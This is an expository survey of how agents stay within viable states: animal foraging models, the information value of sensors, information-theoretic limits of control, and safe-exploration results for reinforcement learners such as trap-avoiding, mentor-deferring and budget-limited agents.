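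Engineers face this problem when they choose bounds for a disturbance. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out that wide bounds shrink the computed safe set and leave a learning robot little room to move, while the real disturbance may exceed narrow bounds and void the safety guarantee. In their experiment, a small quadrotor learned to fly up and down close to the ground before they switched on a fan, a disturbance it had not encountered. A safety policy designed for a range of disturbances could still let the quadrotor hit the ground. A version that kept comparing its observations with the assumed bounds detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region. This check can warn the agent that its list of states is incomplete, though it doesn't complete the list.

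The "states" may also be rival theories about how the world works. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, imagine a committee of farmers and local officials managing a lake polluted by phosphorus. The members agree on what to measure, what they can control and which limits to respect. The farms must be able to release a minimum amount of phosphorus, and its concentration in the water must stay below a maximum. But the members disagree about how quickly the lake loses phosphorus and how much its sediment puts back.

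The *guaranteed viability kernel* contains the states from which the committee can keep the lake within its limits despite these conflicting models. Each member could compute a separate kernel, but the overlap of those kernels may be too large. From a certain state, the committee may have to cut phosphorus input under one model, while under another the farms may survive only if it rises. The overlap includes that state because each model has a suitable action, even though no single action suits both.

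### The agent's own reserves

S(u, e) leaves out the agent's own condition, and a change in that condition can reverse the ranking of two actions even if the environment stays the same. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (2015) describes a well-known prediction of such a reversal, the energy budget rule. An animal chooses between a steady food source and a variable one with the same average yield. It should take the steady source if it can expect to end the day with enough energy to last the night, and the variable one otherwise.

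An animal needs 10 units of energy by nightfall and can choose one of two food sources. One gives 4 units, and the other gives 0 or 8 with equal probability. If the animal has 7 units, the steady source guarantees survival and the variable one gives it a 50% chance. If it has 4, the steady source leaves it with 8 and it starves, while the variable one gives it a 50% chance of survival.

Korn and Bach (2018), in *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, tested people on a similar problem. Participants earned money if they kept their energy points above zero for five virtual days. Each day, the game showed one of two equally likely weather types, and the participant then chose to forage or wait. Waiting always lost them 1 point. In one version, foraging gained them 1 point with probability 0.6 in good weather and 0.1 in bad weather; otherwise,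 they lost 2.

On the last day of that version, the right choice depends on the participant's energy and not on the weather. A participant with 2 points should wait, because waiting guarantees survival and a failed attempt to forage means starvation. A participant with 1 point should forage, even with a 10% chance of success, because waiting means certain death.

In groups of 28 and 21 people, the chance of foraging successfully that day predicted choices better than any other single variable Korn and Bach tested, including the participants' energy level. In the larger group, adding the optimal five-day policy best explained the remaining variation in choices, so these people did some planning as well as relying on that day's chance of success.

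An agent's reserves can also be a cue to the state of the environment. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) models an animal that must avoid starving or being eaten during a winter of 2,000 time steps. The winter alternates between periods when food is easy to find and periods when it is scarce, each lasting 100 steps on average. The animal chooses how intensively to forage, and foraging more brings more food but also more exposure to predators.

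An animal that knows whether it is in a period of scarcity or plenty should respond to scarcity according to its reserves, which run from 0 to 100. Below 30, it should forage harder when food is scarce, because it is close to starving. Above 30, it should forage less and wait until food is more plentiful.

Higginson and colleagues then simulated animals that did not know the state of the food supply. One estimated it from its whole foraging history, using Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. Another responded only to its current reserves, which tend to be high after a good period and low after a bad one. With the standard settings, their chances of surviving the winter differed by just 0.04 percentage points. The Bayesian animal had a clear advantage only when conditions changed fairly quickly and good and bad periods differed greatly, since reserves take time to rise and fall.

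The same model gives a subtler example of a mapping that goes out of date. Higginson and colleagues changed how long the periods lasted without changing the animals' strategies. Animals that always knew the current state then often did worse than those that relied on reserves or on learning. Their cue was still accurate, but their response to it was suited to the old period lengths.

### Safe food and risky food

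A rule that tracks the environment can also adapt too slowly. For example, an animal might have two food sources, a safe one that always yields 4 units and a risky one that yields 6 in a good environment and 1 in a sparse one. The animal can't see which environment it is in, so it keeps an average of everything each source has yielded and eats from the source with the higher average. If the environment turns sparse after 100 good meals from the risky source, the animal needs 67 poor meals before that average drops below 4.

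An animal that remembers only its last risky meal switches to the safe source after one poor meal, though it must occasionally try the risky source again to learn whether its yields have recovered. This simpler rule would do worse if yields also varied by chance, because a single poor meal would then be weak evidence of a change. Eating from the safe source is better than eating nothing in either environment, and an average of its past yields stays accurate.

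In 2012 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston used natural selection to explain certain systematic departures from rational behaviour in animals. In their explanation, the value an animal places on a food source depends on the animal's own state, which is called state-dependent valuation. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) proposes an alternative mechanism, based on computational limitations, that is arguably much simpler and performs better in the environment they described. Showing that an elaborate rule helps an animal therefore does not show that selection would favour it, since a simpler rule may help more.

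## How much must an agent know about its surroundings to survive?

An agent that forages when it is calm and shelters when it storms needs to know the weather, and a poor sensor may do it more harm than good. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure how much an agent knows.

Its basic quantity is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the environment is in state e with probability p(e), its entropy in bits is

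H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e).

Calm and storm with equal probability have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If nine steps in ten were calm, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "calm" would usually be right. Once the agent observes a cue C, a smaller uncertainty H(E|C) remains. The *mutual information* between environment and cue is the reduction:

I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E|C).

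A perfect forecast of the equally likely weather carries 1 bit, and a cue unrelated to the weather carries none.

These quantities don't measure how useful information is. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) point out in *The fitness value of information* that knowing when the sun rises on Mars counts for as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, though few if any species on Earth have a use for the Martian time. Finding out how much an agent must know therefore requires relating the amount of information, in bits, to survival.

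### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the agent in the calm-and-storm example has a sensor that is right with probability q in either kind of weather. The agent forages when the reading is "calm" and shelters when it is "storm". Its chance of surviving a calm step is 1.00q + 0.95(1 − q), and its chance of surviving a stormy one is 0.95q + 0.80(1 − q). The average is

0.875 + 0.1q.

| Accuracy of sensor | Information per reading | Survival per step | Survival over 20 steps |
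|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.925 | 21% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.935 | 26% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.950 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.965 | 49% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0.975 | 60% |

Always sheltering gives a 0.95 chance of survival. Following the sensor is better only if it is more than 75% accurate, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits per reading. After a reading of "calm", foraging raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points over sheltering if the reading is right and lowers it by 15 if it is wrong, so the reading has to be right more than three times as often as it is wrong. If foraging in a storm were always fatal, the sensor would need to be more than 95% accurate, which corresponds to about 0.71 bits.

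Below the threshold, the agent should ignore the sensor. If it can do this, having the sensor does no harm. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* cites a general result of this kind, that being better informed never lowers an organism's fitness as long as collecting the information doesn't itself reduce fitness, which it usually does. Even a perfect sensor adds only 2.5 percentage points to the 95% chance of survival from sheltering, so an agent that runs a larger risk than that each time it checks the weather would do better to stay in its shelter.

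### What a forecast is worth to a lineage

Desert annual plants have a similar problem. A seed that germinates in a drought year dies without reproducing, so each plant's seeds germinate over several years, which is called bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues calculated how much a forecast would increase such a lineage's long-term growth. Growth multiplies from year to year, and a single year with no survivors ends the lineage, so the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of yearly growth.

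In their simplest model, an organism develops into one of two forms, each of which survives in only one kind of year. The first form multiplies by 7 in its kind of year and the second by 3.5 in the other. If the first kind of year has probability p, and a fraction x of the lineage takes the first form, the average log growth is

p log₂(7x) + (1 − p) log₂(3.5(1 − x)).

This is highest when x = p, whatever the two multipliers are. The lineage then grows more slowly than one with perfect forecasts by exactly H(E), the entropy of the environment. A cue that removes some of that uncertainty raises growth by the same number of bits. For example, if there are ten equally likely environments and each form survives in only one, a tenth of the lineage survives each generation. A 1-bit cue narrows the possibilities to five, so a fifth survives. *Information and fitness* (2007) describes a similar, older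 result by Kelly, who showed that a gambler's information about the outcome limits how fast the winnings can grow.

Having the wrong form usually reduces growth but isn't fatal. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that, even then, a cue cannot raise growth by more bits than the mutual information between the cue and the environment. The gain can be much smaller. In the calm-and-storm example, a lineage whose members share the same weather and always shelter has a log growth of log₂ 0.95, or −0.074 bits per step. A perfect forecast halves that loss, so one bit of information adds 0.037 bits of growth per step. The gain is small because always sheltering, the best action without a forecast, is already nearly as good as acting on one.

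A single robot can't hedge by taking two forms at once, as a lineage can. *The fitness value of information*, an earlier paper by Bergstrom and Lachmann with the same title, also calculates the short-run value of a cue, which is the increase in average payoff over one generation. In the two-form model this is the smaller of 7p and 3.5(1 − p), so it depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. The sensor calculation above also gives a short-run value, which suits an agent with only one life.

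### Scrambling what a system knows

Both calculations compare the best agent that has a cue with the best agent that lacks one. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) instead start with a system as it is and look for the information it needs to keep existing, which they call *semantic information*.

Their method divides the world into a system and its environment and fixes a time span, τ. It also needs a *viability function*, V, a number that measures how far the system still exists at the end of that time. The researcher then imagines scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, without changing how either of them behaves, and lets the same time pass. The *viability value of information* is the difference

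ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare a rock, a hurricane and a bird. Swapping rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble to dust within a year, so the value of information for a rock is very low. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm ocean to cool air, but it would be in much the same condition an hour after being moved to another stretch of warm ocean. A bird that has hidden food for the year is more likely to die if it is moved to a strange forest, because its memory of the hiding places is useless there.

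The scrambling is necessary because a correlation may play no part in survival. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) notes that mutual information can be positive simply because two things share an input.

Scrambling all the information shows that it matters, but not how much of it matters. So Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble it partially, by merging environmental states so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the merger that preserves the least information without changing V, and the amount preserved is the amount of semantic information. For example, a system might know which of two places holds food and also have 1,000 bits about things that never affect it. It then has 1,001 bits of information, of which 1 is semantic.

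One model has five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows which place holds food, and can eat food that is no more than one place away. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, so the agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about its location. But if the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to distinguish between those three. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in the middle or at the right end. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which give an entropy of 1.37 bits, about 60% of what the agent knows.

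The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. If the weather sensor were wrong every time, each reading would still carry a full bit of information, but the agent following it would survive a step with probability 0.875. Scrambling the readings would raise this probability to 0.925.

Scrambling leaves the agent's policy unchanged, so this value can differ from a cue's value to an agent that adapts. With a perfect weather sensor, the agent's chance of survival is 0.975 per step. If the readings are scrambled, the agent keeps following them and its chance falls by 5 percentage points, to 0.925. An agent that knew its sensor had failed would switch to sheltering and lose only 2.5 points. The 0.19 bits in the sensor calculation is therefore the point at which following the sensor becomes better than a different policy, not the agent's semantic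 information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the value of information with the energy needed to acquire it. The thermodynamic minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. In their example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains it an extra half a million joules on average. Real sensors and brains use far more energy than the minimum, but the gap between that minimum and the benefit is enormous.

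### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a flat area at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager detects food within a radius R, turns towards it, and collects any food within a smaller radius r. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its expected lifetime is the viability function.

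They scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its turning direction. A noise level η between 0 and 1 spreads the error evenly over the range from −πη to πη radians, so at η = 1 the forager sets off in a completely random direction. A detection provides log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. They tested 200 noise levels and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each, starting the forager with half a tank of fuel every time.

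Up to a critical noise level, lifetime hardly changed. Beyond it, lifetime fell steeply. The critical level follows from geometry:

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R).

A forager that can reach food within a distance r will collect food it detects at distance R if its heading is off by no more than arcsin(r/R). If it detects food at twice its reach, its heading can be off by 30 degrees, and 2.6 bits per detection are enough. If it detects food at ten times its reach, its heading can be off by only about 6 degrees, and it needs about 5 bits per detection. The formula doesn't include the forager's speed or fuel consumption. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold at different speeds and with three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

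An extra bit made the most difference close to the threshold. With a very noisy sensor, a forager whose aim improved slightly still missed most of the food, and with a precise sensor it had little left to gain. The plateau sloped slightly, because a forager that is a little off course travels farther to each meal. By the strict definition of semantic information, which allows no loss of viability, even those last bits would count. A noiseless heading carries infinitely many bits, so the critical level is more useful as a measure of where losses become serious.

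How long a forager survives without any sense of direction depends on how rich its surroundings are. Sowinski and colleagues derived a formula for this and checked it against their simulations. If the food such a forager finds by chance replaces half the fuel it burns, it lives on average twice as long as its initial fuel would last. If the food replaces all the fuel, the forager is effectively immortal and needs no information to survive.

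### The limits of control

The forager's threshold belongs to one model. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound for controllers in general. They distinguish open-loop control, which acts without sensing the state, from closed-loop control, which uses a sensor. If X is the state of the controlled system and C is the state of the controller, then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

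where ΔH is the amount by which control lowers the system's entropy. Each bit from the sensor can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best blind action removes.

Their example is a switch that is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action makes the final position any more certain. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch only when it is at 1, so it always ends at 0. The sensor's 1 bit of information has removed 1 bit of entropy. With a 75% accurate sensor, the switch ends at 0 three quarters of the time, and its entropy falls by 0.19 bits, which equals the information in the reading. If the controller also had a reset button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it would need no sensor. Likewise, an agent doesn't need to sense its state if it has an action that works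 in every state.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), stated the open-loop term more carefully, as the most entropy that an action chosen without sensing could remove from any starting distribution. A sensor reading narrows the distribution of possible states, and an action may remove more entropy from the narrower distribution than from the original.

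An agent that has to survive faces new disturbances all the time, so it needs a steady supply of information. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that information must reach the controller at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped. They applied this to a bit that flips at random at rate γ, which a controller tries to keep at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time. The minimum rate is

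(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ / (1 − ρ)) bits per unit of time.

If the bit flips once per second on average, keeping it at 0 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second. The minimum is 2.5 bits per second for 90% and 6.5 for 99%. No finite rate is enough for 100%. The result describes a steady state, so it applies better to a variable that can stray and recover, such as temperature, than to one with a limit that is fatal the first time the agent crosses it.

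Living things can survive with very little information about their surroundings. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria navigating towards food use around 0.01 bits of information per second. They also found that at such low rates, an agent that can only sense whether conditions are improving does best to reverse direction at well-chosen moments, as some bacteria do. The gut bacterium *E. coli* instead tumbles to pick a new direction, which performs markedly worse than the theoretical optimum.

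### What the numbers depend on

Any figure for semantic information depends on the time span considered. Hidden food doesn't affect a bird's survival over the next minute, but it may decide whether the bird survives the winter. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), an engineering application of the theory, stresses that the result depends strictly on the moment at which viability is computed. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a time span between 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

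The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the system is the person alone, the environment holds the vital information about the system, but if the system includes the device, that information is internal. They suggest searching for the boundaries and time spans that give the most semantic information, and treating the resulting systems as agents, but they leave this for future work. Such a search would favour systems that depend heavily on information, which may not survive the longest. For example, an agent that always shelters has no semantic information about the weather, yet it outlives one that follows a 60% accurate sensor.

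Researchers also disagree somewhat about who chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined from within the system, unlike a utility function, which an outsider imposes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses it, but argue that almost any goal requires the system to keep existing, so a reasonable viability function captures something nearly all utility functions share. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops the function and measures how scrambling changes the system's future course. This avoids the choice, but it also counts information that changes what an agent does without affecting whether it survives.

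Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as their viability function because the living arrangements of a body are a tiny fraction of all its possible arrangements. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore very unlikely to be alive. They acknowledge that a system can also have low entropy while outside its viable states. Suppose a hundred battery robots have all run flat. They are all in the same absorbing state, so their entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. If half of them were instead alive at the dock with full batteries, the entropy would be 1 bit, and their viability by this measure would be lower. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's five-place model avoids the problem because they made death a high-entropy state, as it is for a decaying body. Touchette and Lloyd's bound has the same limitation, since a controller can use its information to hold a system in a fatal state.

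Kolchinsky and Wolpert's alternative is the probability that the system is within its viability region. This works for the battery robot, whose region is known, but nobody can list the living states of a bacterium. Estimating the probability also requires data from many individuals. Sowinski and colleagues, for example, simulated two million foragers to measure how noise affects lifetime.

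## How can an agent learn what is fatal without dying?

Sowinski and colleagues could measure how noise shortens a forager's life because they could simulate another forager when one died. An agent with a single life learns nothing from a fatal action because it never observes or does anything afterward, so it has to learn from experiences it survived.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two actions. In one environment, action *a* always gives a reward of 1, while action *b* sends the agent to a *trap*, a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and picks *a* first with probability p. It falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so whatever learning rule it uses,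 the risk is at least a half in one of them. To avoid this, the agent needs information about danger from some other source, or a world without traps.

### Worlds where every mistake can be undone

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and make up its losses later. The battery robot's world is not ergodic, because a robot that dies cannot return to any other state.

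Agents commonly explore by taking the action they currently estimate to be best on most steps and a random action on the rest, say 1%. Suppose the battery robot has already learned its one safe round trip, out to distance 1 and straight back. At distance 1 with charge 2, two of its three actions doom it, so each trip has a 0.67% chance of a fatal random choice. After 100 trips, there is a 49% chance that the robot has made at least one such choice. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

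The usual measure of success, *regret*, can hide fatal mistakes. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent collects and what a better-informed policy would have collected. Some researchers calculate it from the agent's current state, taking its past errors as given. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) notes that an agent in a trap then counts as successful, because its remaining actions are all equally bad and none of them adds regret.

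Engineers can often keep an agent's mistakes from being fatal during training. Fisac and colleagues list several examples: a pilot stood ready to take over a learning helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor flew inside a safety net. These arrangements don't carry over well to other settings, and handing control to a pilot is a notorious cause of accidents. A neural network policy trained in a simulator can also perform poorly on the real machine because of small differences between the two. Resets and simulators therefore help only to the extent that training includes the real world's dangers.

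### Why trying everything ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption of ergodicity. They considered agents that must do well in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, traps included. Their standard of success is undemanding. Let V^π be the reward that policy π can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

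V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1.

Past mistakes don't count against it, so even an agent in a trap meets the standard.

The first step of the proof shows that such an agent can never permanently give up a computable course of action. Suppose it has jumped off a low wall a hundred times, gained nothing, and stops for good. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that the 101st jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience so far is the same in both, so it would stop in both, and in the second it would keep missing the maximum reward, which violates the standard. The same argument works for any number of jumps and any computable course of action, so the agent must try every such course infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high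 enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

This step assumes that nothing the agent can do in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and his co-authors call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that already had such a reward would lose nothing if it stopped experimenting. The assumption allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it doesn't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about.

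Second, suppose that a situation keeps recurring in which a certain course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent keeps trying that course, so its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows. If ε is 1%, the chance is below 1% after 459 attempts. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to life in a mental hospital that keeps pens away from its patients.

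For the battery robot, the recurring situation could be sitting at the dock with a full charge, and the course of action could be driving outwards three times. The robot dies the first time it tries this, but an asymptotically optimal robot has to try it unless its rewards are already close to the maximum.

Agents that meet the standard exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces one named Inq. Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it, and it decides again at every step whether to continue. Its chance of exploring falls towards 0 as it runs out of things to learn, but it never stops exploring altogether.

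The theorem does not specify when the fatal experiment happens, and an agent could run for a very long time before it. "Incapacitation" also covers harmless cases, such as a chess program that never had any means of destroying itself. Most importantly, the theorem applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer who rules out worlds where jumping off a wall leads to paradise can build an agent that stops jumping, though it will do badly if one of those worlds turns out to be real.

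### What survivors come to believe

The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights by Bayes's rule and maximises expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version to show how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first and switches to 1 at an unknown time, but there is a 50% chance that it never switches. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the switch is still to come drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the first action from then on.

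An agent like this weighs the risk of dying against the possible gain, so its choices depend heavily on how it estimates that risk. Martin and colleagues found such an estimate in AIXI, whose probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that no observation comes because the agent has died. They proved that this is equivalent to giving AIXI an explicit death state with reward 0, so nobody has to program a value for death. Because that reward stays at 0, making all the other rewards negative turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward along with the rest.

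Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would terminate itself once it was competent enough to find a way. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

Their results on learning are more troubling. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely, and they look the same except that in one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. The agent can never observe its own death, which is the only event that would be evidence for the dangerous world.

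| Steps survived | Probability the agent gives to the dangerous world | Its estimate of the risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the world is dangerous, the true risk is 10% in every row. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's belief shifts towards the safe version of its world each time it survives a risk, and that its estimate of the risk on its actual path goes to 0.

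The reasoning is sound. If half of all such agents lived in each world, 89% of those alive after 20 steps would be in the safe one. But the surviving agents in the dangerous world, which need the warning, become just as confident that they are safe.

This growing confidence covers only risks the agent has run. If the agent can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff, and it never jumps, it learns nothing about the cliff and goes on treating it as possibly fatal. A cautious agent therefore loses its fear only of dangers it meets every day and happens to survive.

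### Knowledge supplied in advance

A designer nearly always knows something about the machine, and the agent can start from that knowledge. Fisac and colleagues let their quadrotor's learning algorithm choose any action inside a computed safe set, but switched to a precomputed safe action at the boundary. The quadrotor began with an uninformative policy and learned to fly without crashing, even though the safety calculation modeled it as a point mass.

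The learner doesn't need to crash, because the equations already include the ground. But it can't discover a danger that the equations leave out, except through a mismatch like the one the fan caused. Plaut and colleagues review other work that gives the agent a list of the actions that cause catastrophe, or a complete policy known to be safe together with regular resets.

### Asking someone who knows

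Much of what people know about danger is hard to write as equations. A pilot may avoid a dangerous manoeuvre only because no pilot flies that way, and might not recognise it as dangerous when asked to approve it. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor and watching. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs.

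The hard part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn, about both the environment and the mentor's policy, from m steps of mentoring that began k steps ago. If V(m, k) is this expected information and η is a constant, its probability of deferring is

β = Σ over m, Σ over k < m, of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (η/m) V(m, k)).

The weights add up to 1, with half going to one-step lessons, a sixth to two-step lessons and a twelfth to three-step lessons. Counting lessons that began earlier gives Mentee some chance of completing a long lesson, even though it decides at each step whether to continue.

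Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring goes to 0 and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't expect to learn a substantial amount forever. Once it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, it would notice if its own results were worse. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy among the possibilities, and that it doesn't look further and further ahead over time.

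Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and the reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, while the other learners explored until they fell into traps.

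This mentor had perfect knowledge of the dangers, which real mentors rarely have. The guarantee also doesn't cover Mentee's own choices. Mentee may die trying a new action that it wrongly concludes is safe and rewarding.

Kosoy closes this gap, with high probability, for a simpler class of environments. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and what the advisor does. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the same state. Since the advisor never enters traps, such an action is safe unless the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. The advisor must also have some minimum chance of choosing the best action, or the agent would never see it. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold, and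 the bound on average loss per step shrinks tenfold.

A small average loss is not enough for an agent that has only one life. Suppose its risk of death at step t is 1/(t + 1). The risk goes to 0, and so does its average, but the chance of surviving T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which also goes to 0. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore work with the product of the per-step survival chances. They require the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including harm to others. The agent never observes the chances themselves.

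They assume *local generalisation* instead of a list of hypotheses. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in a similar situation adds a risk no greater than a constant times the distance between the two. The agent asks for help when it is far from anything it has seen. They proved that this isn't enough in the worst case, where an agent whose rate of asking falls to 0 is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor that can always avoid one. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when no mistake is catastrophic.

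The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, gets no resets and may never see the same state twice. Its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both still go to 0. The authors believe this may be the first such proof.

However, it can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

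All these results rely on the mentor to discover what is fatal. A human mentor knows that cliffs are deadly because other people have died falling off them.

### Learning from near-failures

An agent without a mentor may still get some warning before it fails. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines a state's *safety measure* as the number of actions that keep the agent in the viability kernel, or their volume if actions vary continuously. For the battery robot, the measure is 2 at the dock with charge 3 and at distance 1 with charge 3, 1 in the other four safe states, and 0 in the doomed ones. It shows how precisely the agent must act rather than how close it is to death. At the dock with charge 1, for example, the robot has only one safe action, but that action is to wait.

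The agent can learn the measure without a model. After each step, it records 0 for the action if the action led to failure, and otherwise the current estimate for the state it reached. The zeros spread backwards from failures to the states that lead to them, much as in the deletion algorithm. But the deletion algorithm finds failures by calculation, while this learner has to fail to get its first zeros. The battery robot has nine combinations of state and action that use up its last unit of charge, so learning each one separately would take at least nine deaths.

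Heim and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that similar states and actions have similar measures. Their learner uses an optimistic estimate of the safe set for its calculations, so that it doesn't rule out safe actions too early, and a cautious estimate for choosing what to try. Among the actions it considers safe enough, it picks the one it is least certain about.

They tested this on a simulated hovering spaceship and a simple model of a running leg. Both learners approximated the safe set well. The spaceship crashed in about 20 of 250 trials and the leg in about 40 of 500 (8% for each), with a restart after every crash.

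The leg's learner found the edge of the safe set with few or no failures where the measure shrank gradually towards it. At one edge the measure dropped abruptly, and the learner had to fail repeatedly to find that edge. An agent can therefore learn from near-failures only about dangers that build up gradually. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical, because it does not guarantee safety during learning.

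### Spending a budget on exploration

Some deaths result from many small losses. An agent that can afford a few of them can learn from losing. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study this with a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose odds the agent doesn't know. It starts with a budget B, each pull changes the budget by −1, 0 or +1, and the game ends when nothing is left. If a player always pulls the same arm, the chance of eventual ruin is

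(probability of losing / probability of winning)^B,

or 1 if losing is at least as likely as winning. The safest arm isn't always the most profitable:

| Arm | Wins | Loses | Average gain per pull | Chance of ruin with a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| Busy | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 13% |

In a bandit problem without ruin, an agent can explore freely at first and exploit what it learns later. When ruin is possible, early losses can stop the agent for good, so Riou and colleagues have it exploit first and explore later. They divide the budget among the arms and stop pulling an arm once it has lost its share, so the agent is ruined only if every arm uses up its share.

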